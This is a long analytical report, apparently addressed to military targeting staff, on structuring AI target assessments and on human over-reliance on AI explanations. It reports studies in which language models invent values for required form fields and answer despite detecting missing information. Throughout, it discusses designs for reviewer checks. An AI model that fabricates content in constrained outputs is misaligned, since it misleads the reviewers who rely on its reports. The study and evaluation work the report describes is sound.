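Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in every run. Opus refused in 39 of 53 runs. These refusals were honest, but software that requires a completed form would treat them as errors.

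In another test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. The field for the customer's mood accepted only listed values, and the model chose one, such as "frustrated", in all 20 runs. The quotation field accepted any text, and the model never invented a quotation there but wrote "no quote available". The template also has both kinds of field, so a reviewer could see a careful rationale for Building A beside a credibility rating that the model made up.

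As an earlier example showed, masking removes "unknown" when the schema does not list it. Usman's results suggest that listing it is often not enough. Under constrained decoding, five open models could choose "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty. In about 200 runs, they never did so in the three fields that described the reaction, but did so 12 times in a less important field. An instruction not to guess also failed with four of six models when the form required an answer.

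Usman wrote the test cases, which cover only two civilian subjects. Newer models may do better. Results for one subject don't carry over to another. For example, Sonnet invented a public reaction in 90% of runs on the required form, but refused every time to invent the customer's words.

Developers can make the problem worse. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract data from images, uses a prompt that tells models to choose the first value listed for a required field when the image lacks the information and the schema sets no default. If a targeting form listed "none" first under "civilian presence", a model following that rule would report no civilians whenever it could not tell whether any were present.

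### Models that notice a gap and answer anyway

Some models detect that information is missing but answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave leading models questions that lacked an essential fact. The models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of them.

The researchers then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on such questions and used another model to evaluate its reasoning. The trained model identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. It therefore answered in at least 14% of cases despite having identified that information was missing.

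To fix this, they trained the model to check whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. Afterward, the model declined to answer almost every time it had detected a gap. This is another reason for a staff that can't retrain its model to have it list the gaps before the rationale, though the order of the fields may have a much smaller effect than training.

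Vague questions cause similar trouble. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition in which they were the hardest category for every model. The benchmark's designers had found that models tended to pick a plausible but unsupported reading, even when the prompt told them to ask for more information.

Tests that divide questions into answerable and unanswerable don't suit Building A well. The three sources justify an estimate of 75%, so the model should give that estimate and state what would improve it. Asking a second model "Is anything missing?" is a poor way to check that statement.

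Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such checkers on notes that summarised medical consultations. Each checker scored an intact note and a version with one error. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

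The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the two methods that worked this way caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of intact notes. The omission in the Building A case is harder to catch, because the missing fact may not appear in any document. People who know what such an assessment needs would have to write the list, including items such as the date of the last daytime view of the entrances.

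Software could also mark gaps in the material before the model reads it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. The best model scored 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed omissions and false reports. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised the scores of the three models tested with markers by 35.7% on average. These models are now old, but adding markers takes little work. For Building A, the software could add a line to the input saying "Entrances, daytime: no image on file".

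Models can also list information as missing when it is available. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) proposes asking a model several times what information is missing, combining its answers into one claim, and verifying that claim. Without that check, a model could report "no recent imagery" of Building A while citing an image taken four days ago.

### What readers overlook

People also tend to assume they have enough information. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), 1,261 Americans read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. One group read arguments on both sides. The others read only the arguments for merging or only those against, along with one neutral fact.

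People who had read only one side rated the adequacy of their information as highly as the full group did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Those who had read the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely than the full group to recommend it, and those who had read the case against were 32 points less likely. Most of those who later read the other side kept their original recommendation (64% in one group and 68% in the other). The two groups recommended merging about as often as the full group only when their answers were combined. A gaps field gives readers less than the other side's case did, because it reports that facts are missing without supplying them.

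*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how people judge products with incomplete descriptions. People often assume that the missing features match the ones they can see, so they expect a beautiful product to work well. Experts notice omissions more often because they know what to look for, and explicit cues help other people notice them. A reviewer who sees three rows supporting "ammunition store" in an evidence table might similarly assume that a check for civilians, missing from the table, would fit the pattern.

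*Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought more about what they did not know while answering trivia questions were less overconfident. In two further studies, having people list unknowns before rating their confidence substantially reduced their overconfidence. Reading a model's list takes much less thought than writing one, so it may not have the same effect.

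### Missing data behind a risk score

Hospitals face a similar design problem when an AI system estimates a patient's risks from incomplete records. *The HEART Interface* (Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for an intensive care unit that treats patients after heart and chest surgery. The researchers spent 16 months designing it with clinicians and AI experts.

For each complication, such as a stroke, a dot marks the estimated risk on a bar from 0% to 100%, and a line through the dot shows the range of uncertainty. A dashed border means that the range crosses from one risk category into another. The overview of patients normally hides minimal risks, but shows one if its range reaches the moderate category.

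For Building A, the dot would be at 75%. The line could run from 50% (the estimate without the informant) to 90% (the estimate if the post is independent). The line would cross three of the official likelihood bands, so the entry would have a dashed border. The rule for minimal risks would be even more useful for civilian presence. A low estimate based on an old image should have a wide range, and the rule would keep that estimate on the screen.

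The range shows how much the uncertainty matters but not which information is missing, so a targeting display would still need the list of gaps beside it. Copying one of HEART's labels would also be risky. When the system predicts no moderate or high risks, it displays "No adverse events predicted at this time." A similar label for civilians would need to give the date of the last check, because otherwise it could appear over a building that nobody had checked. The designers had experts walk through the interface, which can reveal confusing features but can't show that the interface improves decisions.

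### Rules for the gaps field

Every field with a fixed list of values needs an empty value for each kind of gap and a separate value for "checked, none found". The earlier sample schema required at least one entry under "gaps", which could lead a model to invent one for a well-documented building. A fixed checklist would be safer, with an answer, or the reason there is none, beside each item.

A staff can test this by deleting the source behind an answer and running the model again. The answer should change to the right empty value. When scoring output for targeting, a missing field should count as an error, because a reviewer may not realise that it should be there. Two benchmarks named *ExtractBench* (2026) differ on this point. The first, for data extraction, treats an explicitly empty field differently from one missing from the output. The second gives credit for correctly leaving a field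 empty, but scores a missing field the same way.

The model should also state why each piece of information is missing, but it often lacks the information to do so. An empty search result doesn't show that nobody collected the information. The software should therefore record which databases it searched and which it could not open, and the model should write "never collected" only if the collection records support it. To test whether the model gives the right reasons, the staff could run the Building A case once with no view of the entrances and once with a two-year-old view. The entry should change from "never collected" or "not found" to "out of date". Sometimes the reason is evidence, for example if someone has recently put up screens to hide the entrances.

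The template should also identify which gap, if filled, would most change the judgement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a daytime image would show families at the door 5% of the time if Building A were an ammunition store and 50% of the time if it were not. Seeing families would multiply the odds that it is a store by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, and seeing none would multiply them by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9.

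| Gap | Possible finding | New likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Recent civilian use | Families at the door | 23% |
| Recent civilian use | No families | 85% |
| Origin of the post | Copied from the informant | 75% |
| Origin of the post | Independent witness | 90% |

The civilian-use gap matters more here because filling it could overturn the judgement. Staff could test the model's choice of gap on old cases by supplying each missing item in turn and seeing which one changes the likelihood most. But an unchecked question about civilians should stay at the top of the ranking even if the answer would barely change the likelihood, because a building can be an ammunition store and still have families living in it.

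To limit stock phrases such as "further collection recommended", the staff should require the model to state in each entry what is missing, when it was last available, and what would settle the question. Banning the phrases would be easy to get around, as with "clearly" in the rationale. For Building A, the model could write, "There is no daytime view of the entrances on file. A weekday image would show whether families use them." Software can compare entries across buildings and flag repeated ones. A person should review the flagged entries, because some repetition will be justified, such as when cloud hides a whole district. The staff could also give the model the missing image and run it again. If the model still writes "further collection recommended", the phrase did not depend on the evidence.

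## Whether readers still rely mainly on the prose

Even a precise entry under "gaps" has no effect if the reviewer reads only the rationale and clicks "accept". Whether reviewers rely mainly on the prose depends partly on how "rely" is defined. It could mean that they look at the prose more than at the other fields, say that the prose decided the matter, or change their decisions when the prose changes.

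The time reviewers spend on the prose, what they say they relied on, and what affects their decisions don't always match. A reviewer might spend half a minute on the rationale for Building A, because sentences take longer to read than a number, and then base the decision on the 75% score. Another might study the evidence grid and sincerely report that it settled the question, yet accept every recommendation that comes with a confident paragraph. The effect on decisions matters most in targeting, but it is also the hardest to measure, because researchers have to vary the prose while holding everything else constant.

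### Where people look

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 paid online workers as they questioned language models about topics chosen from a list. The workers either scored one answer at a time or compared two side by side. Webcam software estimated their gaze position about ten times a second and also logged the position of the mouse.

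On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They finished short answers quickly and reread them, but lingered near the top of long ones. When two answers appeared side by side, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one and on the top middle of the left-hand one. But individuals differed greatly. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all.

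If reviewers read the template the same way, they would focus most on the judgement and rationale and least on the gaps, which come last. This is a guess, because the workers read text, sometimes with bullet points, and had no evidence table or probability beside it.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 participants in a laboratory, all with at least a master's degree. The participants read two model answers to each prompt on separate screens and chose the better one. They read the answers they chose differently from those they rejected. This study also used ordinary answers, so neither experiment shows how readers divide attention between a paragraph, a table and a score.

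Attention is also a weak guide to what people decide. Chang and colleagues trained software to predict which of two answers a worker preferred, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The software was right about 55% of the time from the text alone and 64% when it also had the gaze and mouse records.

### Who opens the evidence

A simpler measure of attention is whether people open the evidence at all. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to assess eight claims of the kind fact-checkers handle, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system predicted "true" or "false" and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half the predictions were wrong. The same page included two evidence documents, each hidden until the participant clicked on it.

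The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group also saw a prose explanation of the verdict, and another saw one of why the system was more or less certain. The third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened both every time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the prose explanation probably caused the difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often gave people enough to decide.

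People open far less of the evidence when it is on another website. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with an answer from an invented model called Theta. Four of the answers included links to sources. Of the participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one for all four answers. Overall, participants clicked a link for about a quarter of the answers with sources.

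The 64% is an upper limit on how many people checked everything, because some may have opened a document without reading it carefully. Still, the large difference between the two studies suggests that reviewers are much more likely to see the informant's exact words when the grid includes them than when it links to a report in another system.

### What people say they used

After each decision, Warren and colleagues asked participants what kinds of information they had based it on. They could name more than one. The table shows how often participants named each kind.

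| Information | Explanation of certainty | Explanation of verdict | No real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence documents | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |
| AI verdict | 40% | 46% | 38% |
| Certainty percentage | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 16% | 26% |

Readers in all three groups named the evidence more often than the explanation, so by this measure they did not rely mainly on the prose. The gap in the first column could be due to chance.

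People can be wrong about how they made a decision, and in a fact-checking task it sounds respectable to say they relied on the evidence. The researchers had also withheld the names of the sources and told participants to treat all of the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants disliked this, and several said they found it hard to trust documents of unknown origin. Some tried to guess the origin from the format or the language. Many treated statistics as a sign of a good source, even though a figure is only as reliable as its author, who was unknown here. An evidence grid with reliability ratings might reduce the need for such guesses, but precise numbers in a row could still impress a reviewer more than they should.

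Participants who trusted the AI system more named its explanations more often and the evidence less often, though both relationships were weak. The paper's figures on trust also appear to contain an error. Across all participants, trust had a positive correlation (0.43) with the tendency to follow the AI, but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. The overall and within-group figures can't plausibly both be right, because the groups hardly differed in trust or in how often they followed the AI.

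### What changes the decision

Kim and colleagues tested the effect on decisions most directly. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without a prose explanation, and with or without sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta provided | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
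| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources was more useful because it increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The last row is the closest to the template, which also combines prose with sources. In that condition, people agreed with wrong answers 76.9% of the time, nearly as often as when they saw only the answer, so the explanation had cancelled most of the benefit of the sources.

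The overall level of agreement is a poor measure of Theta's influence. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so that participants would need help. Many participants would therefore have picked the wrong answer without Theta, which explains why they agreed more with its bare wrong answers than with its bare right ones. The differences between rows are a better measure, because every version used the same questions.

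Readers also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated Theta's justification 5.52 out of 7 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), separates an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) from its utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). Theta's wrong explanations were plausible but hindered readers. The Howard University raters likewise gave poorly grounded responses high marks for plausibility.

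Readers were somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve wrong explanations did. One stated that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planned which explanations would contain contradictions, so some of the gap may come from the particular questions. A reviewer could just as easily miss a mismatch between the rationale for Building A and the grid below it, unless software has already flagged it.

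Kim and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations. In their own experiment, explanations increased readers' agreement and raised their confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 when Theta was wrong and gave no sources. But every explanation was one paragraph of at most 180 words, and the researchers did not vary the length, so their results can't show whether the template's two-sentence rationale would persuade people less than a full paragraph.

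### An experiment that nearly ignored the AI

Warren and colleagues found no such effect of prose on decisions. Their participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They used the prediction 58% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 52% with an explanation of its certainty, and 54% with neither, and the differences could easily be due to chance. They were still more likely to use correct predictions (73%) than wrong ones (36%).

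People said they had used the prose explanations in about 60% of decisions, yet removing the explanations made no detectable difference to what they decided. They named the certainty percentage in only 31% of decisions, but they used 63% of the predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. This gap may overstate the percentage's influence, because each percentage appears to have belonged to a particular claim. If so, the comparison is between two different sets of four claims, and the high-certainty claims may have been easier to confirm from the documents.

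People behaved quite differently in an earlier version of the task. Before the main experiment, the researchers watched five people work through the claims while thinking aloud. The first three had to decide whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. They often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, because they could answer without them.

That was a problem for a study of AI explanations, so the researchers changed the task. They replaced "true" and "false" with "use AI prediction" and "do more research". They also set a limit of five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and explanations disappeared. The last two pilot participants paid more attention to the AI.

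People kept opening the documents even after the researchers had steered them towards the AI, which makes the finding about evidence more convincing. But how much people rely on a model depends on the question they have to answer. Reviewers check the sources when asked "Is Building A an ammunition store?" but look to the recommendation when asked "Do you accept this recommendation?" The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" was answering the second kind of question, though three people are too few to prove the pattern.

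### Less trust, but no more editing

Both of these experiments asked members of the public to make quick decisions. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who spent much longer on each task. The participants edited two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants could ask a chatbot questions about the papers as they worked.

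Each person used two displays, one for each draft. The ordinary display let them click on a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the matching passage in a paper. The other display, PaperTrail, broke both the answer and the papers into claims. It showed the relevant claims from the papers on teal cards if the answer included them and on red cards if it left them out, with the supporting evidence for each. A bar at the top showed how many of the relevant claims the answer covered. PaperTrail is close to an evidence grid with a list of omissions.

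The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived the editing:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. The calculation ignores common words such as "the".

| Measure | Ordinary display | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
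| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on the evidence | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.137 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two displays had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, PaperTrail lowered trust and was harder to use, but had no detectable effect on anything else. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call the difference in clicks "marginally significant", but its p-value of 0.137 is too high for that description.

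The participants' comments help explain why doubt did not lead to more editing. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and more than half of the participants mentioned the time pressure. The chatbot took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant made no edits and spent the time checking the chatbot's answers. Another didn't believe all of the system's output but thought it was close enough for the task. Several found the display cluttered on a laptop screen.

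The design also separated the warnings from the draft that participants were editing, which is where the researchers measured reliance. The red and teal cards applied to the chatbot's answers. To act on a red card, a participant had to notice the omission in the answer, work out whether the draft had the same problem, and then rewrite the draft. In the template, the warning and the judgement concern the same building, so a reviewer would have less work.

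The amount of editing also doesn't show whether the edits were good, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the finished texts. Someone who corrected the only false sentence in a draft would score near 1, while someone who reworded every sentence but left the error in would score much lower. The ordinary display also showed source passages, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting evidence and can't show what would happen with prose alone.

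The study's exclusions may have made participants look more careful than they were. Of the 38 people who finished, the researchers excluded 12 whose data they considered invalid, including people who had rushed through both tasks without using the displays. This is normal in a study of how people use a display, but a targeting staff has to worry about reviewers who ignore the evidence.

### What "no detectable difference" can mean

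A result like 0.73 against 0.75 is easy to misread as proof that the display had no effect on editing. With 26 people, it only rules out a large one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference, but the spread of the scores allows a rough estimate. The standard deviations were 0.21 and 0.29. If people's scores on the two drafts were unrelated, the margin would be:

2.06 × √(0.21² + 0.29²) ÷ √26 ≈ 0.14

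The margin would be smaller if people who edited one draft heavily also tended to edit the other heavily. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.10. PaperTrail could therefore have lowered reliance by about 0.1 without the study detecting it. Participants changed about 27% of the text with the ordinary display, so a drop of that size would mean changing about 37% with PaperTrail, or about a third more. Shrinking the margin to 0.05 would take between 100 and 200 people.

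An average can also stay the same because people moved in opposite directions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest the display may have reassured some participants and alarmed others. The scores were more spread out with PaperTrail than without it, which fits this explanation, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

The same caution applies to the larger fact-checking experiment, where participants used 39% of the wrong predictions when they saw an explanation of the verdict and 36% when they saw none. With about 70 people in each group and four wrong predictions per person, the margin of error on that difference is roughly eight points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations without sources raised agreement with wrong answers by about five points. The fact-checking experiment could not have reliably detected an effect that small, and its results are consistent with one,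 so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

### Why the results differ

The experiments also differed in almost everything else.

| | Kim and colleagues | Warren and colleagues | Martin-Boyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two answers | Use a prediction or do more research | Edit a 300-word draft |
| Readers | American adults recruited online | English speakers recruited online | NASA scientists and engineers |
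| Evidence | Links to other websites | Two documents on the same page | Claims and passages in a side panel |
| Time | About a minute per question | At most five minutes per claim | About 20 minutes per draft |
| Reliance | Same answer as the model | Choosing to use the prediction | Share of the draft left unchanged |

The effort of checking probably explains much of the difference in how many people looked at the evidence. Kim and colleagues' participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them. This comparison may overstate how much the sources helped, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Still, most people who opened a source when Theta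 was wrong answered incorrectly, even though the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

The effort of acting on a doubt may matter just as much. In the fact-checking task, a doubtful participant could click "do more research" without knowing the right answer. Theta's readers had to commit to the opposite answer. The NASA participants had to rewrite a technical text on an unfamiliar subject, and they reported the doubt but did not visibly act on it. For a targeting reviewer, rejecting a recommendation may take one click but a lot of explaining afterwards. If accepting takes one click and no explanation, a better evidence grid may make reviewers more worried without making them accept less often.

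Expertise is harder to assess. The NASA participants were experienced researchers, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who already knew the papers well. The participants were therefore experts reading material they did not know well, as an intelligence analyst faced with a new district may be. Participants with more education were less confident in their edited text when they used PaperTrail, but not when they used the ordinary display. The researchers calculated dozens of correlations, so this one may well be a coincidence.

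The form of the prose could be another reason. The explanations in the fact-checking study quoted specific passages in numbered points, and the source documents were on the same page. Some participants said that a mismatch between the two had exposed errors in the AI's logic. Theta's explanations presented facts without giving their sources. A rationale for Building A that cites the row behind each sentence would be more like the fact-checking explanations than Theta's. Warren and colleagues warn, however, that an explanation which quotes evidence selectively could be very persuasive, especially when the documents are too long for readers to check.

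No experiment changed only one of these conditions, so how much each contributed is unknown. Together, the experiments show at most that readers use evidence when it is in front of them, and that prose reduces how much of it they open. Prose can also make readers agree more often with a wrong answer.

### Setting the prose against the grid

None of these studies recruited military or intelligence staff. The officials and officers tested at the National War College come closest, but they were not given a model's output to accept or reject. The experiments with AI also had no consequences beyond the study. Reviewers might be more careful when a strike is real, or the pressure to keep up might make them less careful.

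The experiments also never tested cases where the prose and the structured fields conflicted, which would settle the question. A staff could do this with its own reviewers and a set of old or invented cases. For each case, it would write two rationales, one confident and one cautious, and two evidence grids, one with strong independent sources and one with weak or copied ones. Each reviewer would see one of the four combinations for a given case. The test should leave out the likelihood, because reviewers might just follow the number.

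Suppose reviewers accepted the judgement this often (the figures are invented):

| | Strong grid | Weak grid |
|---|---|---|
| Confident rationale | 80% | 60% |
| Cautious rationale | 65% | 45% |

Changing the rationale shifts acceptance by 15 percentage points, and changing the grid shifts it by 20. The two mixed versions are the most informative because the grid and the rationale favor different decisions, so the higher acceptance rate shows which one reviewers follow more. Reviewers accept 65% of the cases with a strong grid and a cautious rationale, and 60% of those with a weak grid and a confident rationale. They seem to follow the grid slightly more than the prose.

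With 200 decisions on each mixed version, the margin of error on that five-point gap would be between nine and ten points, so the staff could not tell which field had more influence. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 720 decisions on each version, and more if the same few reviewers made them. A smaller test would still be worth running because it could show whether a confident rationale leads people to accept a weak case at all. For Building A, the staff would pair the glib paragraph with the accurate grid and count how many reviewers still accept.

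The test should run at the speed of real operations. Palantir's own figures for planning work out to about 14 seconds per strike, whereas participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent more than a minute on a trivia question even when they opened no sources.

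## Changing the order and procedure of review

If a staff can't make the rationale less persuasive, it can still change when the reviewer reads it and what the reviewer must do before accepting a recommendation. Any such step adds time. At Maven's reported pace, a compulsory 30-second wait on each of 1,000 recommendations would add more than eight hours of reviewing.

### The reviewer's judgement first

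People who see advice early tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. To counter this, the software could show the reviewer the three sources on Building A and ask for a likelihood and a main reason before revealing the model's output. A reviewer who has written "55%, mostly because of the informant" can then compare their own estimate with the model's 75%.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied when participants saw an AI's suggestion. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. Some participants answered alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. Others answered with the suggestion and then again with it hidden. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the doctors did worse if they had seen its suggestion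 first.

Deciding before seeing the AI's help protected people only partially. On cases the AI got wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 15 to 21 percentage points after they saw its help, depending on the type of explanation. These figures compare unaided first answers with assisted second ones, so they apparently come from people who had already committed to an answer.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice can also make experts too reluctant to change their minds. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies in which radiologists who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. Other participants were faster and more confident when the advice came first. One study found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders.

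Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion, based on the dermatology results, that users give their own diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider. If a reviewer entered "ammunition store" for Building A, the model would present the case that it is an ordinary warehouse. This would help with what a hurried person does worst, which is considering alternatives, and would add the field for alternatives that the template lacks.

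A staff could also have the reviewer and the model judge separately, then combine their judgements by formula. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy, based on data that include diagnoses by 116 dermatologists. For Building A, the formula should not treat the two judgements as independent, because both would depend on the same informant.

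### Evidence for each option and no recommendation

A more radical design never shows a recommendation. Miller (2023) proposed this design, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, using skin cancer as an example. The doctor picks one of seven diagnoses and sees the evidence for and against it. For basal cell carcinoma, a lesion on the back that sometimes bleeds counts in favour, while itchiness and an asymmetric shape count against. The doctor can then try another diagnosis.

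*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version called EvaSkan. The materials for a user study, *Domain 2*, pair it with a second interface that recommends one diagnosis and shows evidence only for and against that diagnosis. Participants used sliders to rate the likelihood of each of seven diagnoses, and compared the two interfaces on four scales from −5 to 5. The materials contain the questions but no results, so they don't show which interface was more accurate or whether experts and beginners preferred different ones. One weakness is that the participants' tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, told them they did not need to view every hypothesis. A reviewer with the same freedom could look up "ammunition store", find three supporting rows and never open "warehouse".

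Le and colleagues have published results for the same design applied to house prices. They recruited 302 people online, gave them six facts about each of 12 houses and asked whether each house's price was low, medium or high. The software expressed each fact's contribution as a *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if the fact supports an option and negative if it counts against it. The researchers' model added the weights as if the facts were independent, so it would have counted the online post about Building A twice.

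One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the model's choice, unlabelled | Evidence for all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
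| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for 12 houses | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The difference between the first two rows of the table shows how well people told good output from bad: 8 points with a recommendation, 5 with unlabelled evidence and 22 with evidence for all options. Hiding the recommendation only made the second group agree less often with good and bad output alike, because many of them could not interpret the evidence and ignored it. A staff that shows evidence before the recommendation should therefore label each piece of evidence with the explanation it supports. The three groups took about the same time, so on the evidence so far this change adds the least time to review.

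The model was wrong about half the houses, which favored the design, because any display that reduces agreement with the model looks good when half its advice is bad. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the recommendation would lead to more appropriate decisions (following right answers and departing from wrong ones) than the design once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. No group judged its own answers well either, since all three Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%.

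Evidence can also mislead without a recommendation. For one house, every fact favoured a medium price and everyone in the third group chose medium, but the actual price was high. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a separate behavioural experiment in which decisions did not improve significantly and participants engaged little with the evidence. Evidence on both sides helps people who read it, but changing the layout can't guarantee that they will.

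### Prose on request

The interface could also hide the rationale behind a button and keep the judgement, grid, scores and gaps visible. The reviewer would then see the evidence before the argument. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who did not receive a real explanation opened more of the evidence than those who did.

The dermatology study allows a rough estimate of the effect of adding prose, because some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also read a language model's explanation. The table shows how the public's accuracy changed with the AI's help.

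| | Prediction only | Prediction with prose |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| All cases | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

Prose helped overall because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images. If the same changes held for a model that was right 75% of the time, prose would still help overall, as long as both kinds of error mattered equally. It would do net harm once an error on a case the AI got wrong mattered just over twice as much as an error on a case it got right. A staff that fears accepting a false target more than missing a real one has reason to hide the prose.

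The doctors did best with the prediction alone, and wrong advice did not mislead them as it did the public. Zewe quotes the study's lead author as saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. That may be true, but the doctors' first answer was also right only 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong advice could not lower their score much. An experienced analyst who scores much higher unaided might see a larger drop.

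Hiding the recommendation itself until someone asks for it is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick decision to make people think. Le and colleagues list three other forms: deciding first, waiting 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and seeing an explanation without the answer. They report that such designs have reduced overreliance but take longer and lower trust. One of the studies behind that summary could not have tested whether people resist bad advice, because its AI was always right. A button for the rationale adds almost no time when reviewers don't use it, while a fixed wait delays every case equally, whether or not the reviewer uses the time to think.

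### One source before acceptance

A stricter procedure locks the "accept" button until the reviewer has checked a source. The software should choose the source, because reviewers will otherwise pick the shortest. For Building A, it should choose the informant's report, because the judgement depends on it.

A reviewer can open a document without reading it, so the software could also require an answer to a question that the reviewer can answer only by reading it, such as "When was the informant inside?" The report gives no date, so the reviewer would have to enter "not stated" and would find a weakness in the case.

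A prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) offers a simple way to display such checks. It uses blue points for evidence the user has confirmed and grey points for evidence that only the AI has extracted. If the grid for Building A had one blue point and two grey ones, the next officer would know that only one of the three pieces of evidence had been confirmed.

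Nobody seems to have tested a compulsory check of this kind on targeting staff. People who are forced to open a source may gain less than those who choose to. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, opening a source added about a minute per question. At that rate, 1,000 checks would take nearly 17 hours, so a staff short of time might require them only when a judgement depends on one doubtful source.

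### Reasoning the reviewer can edit

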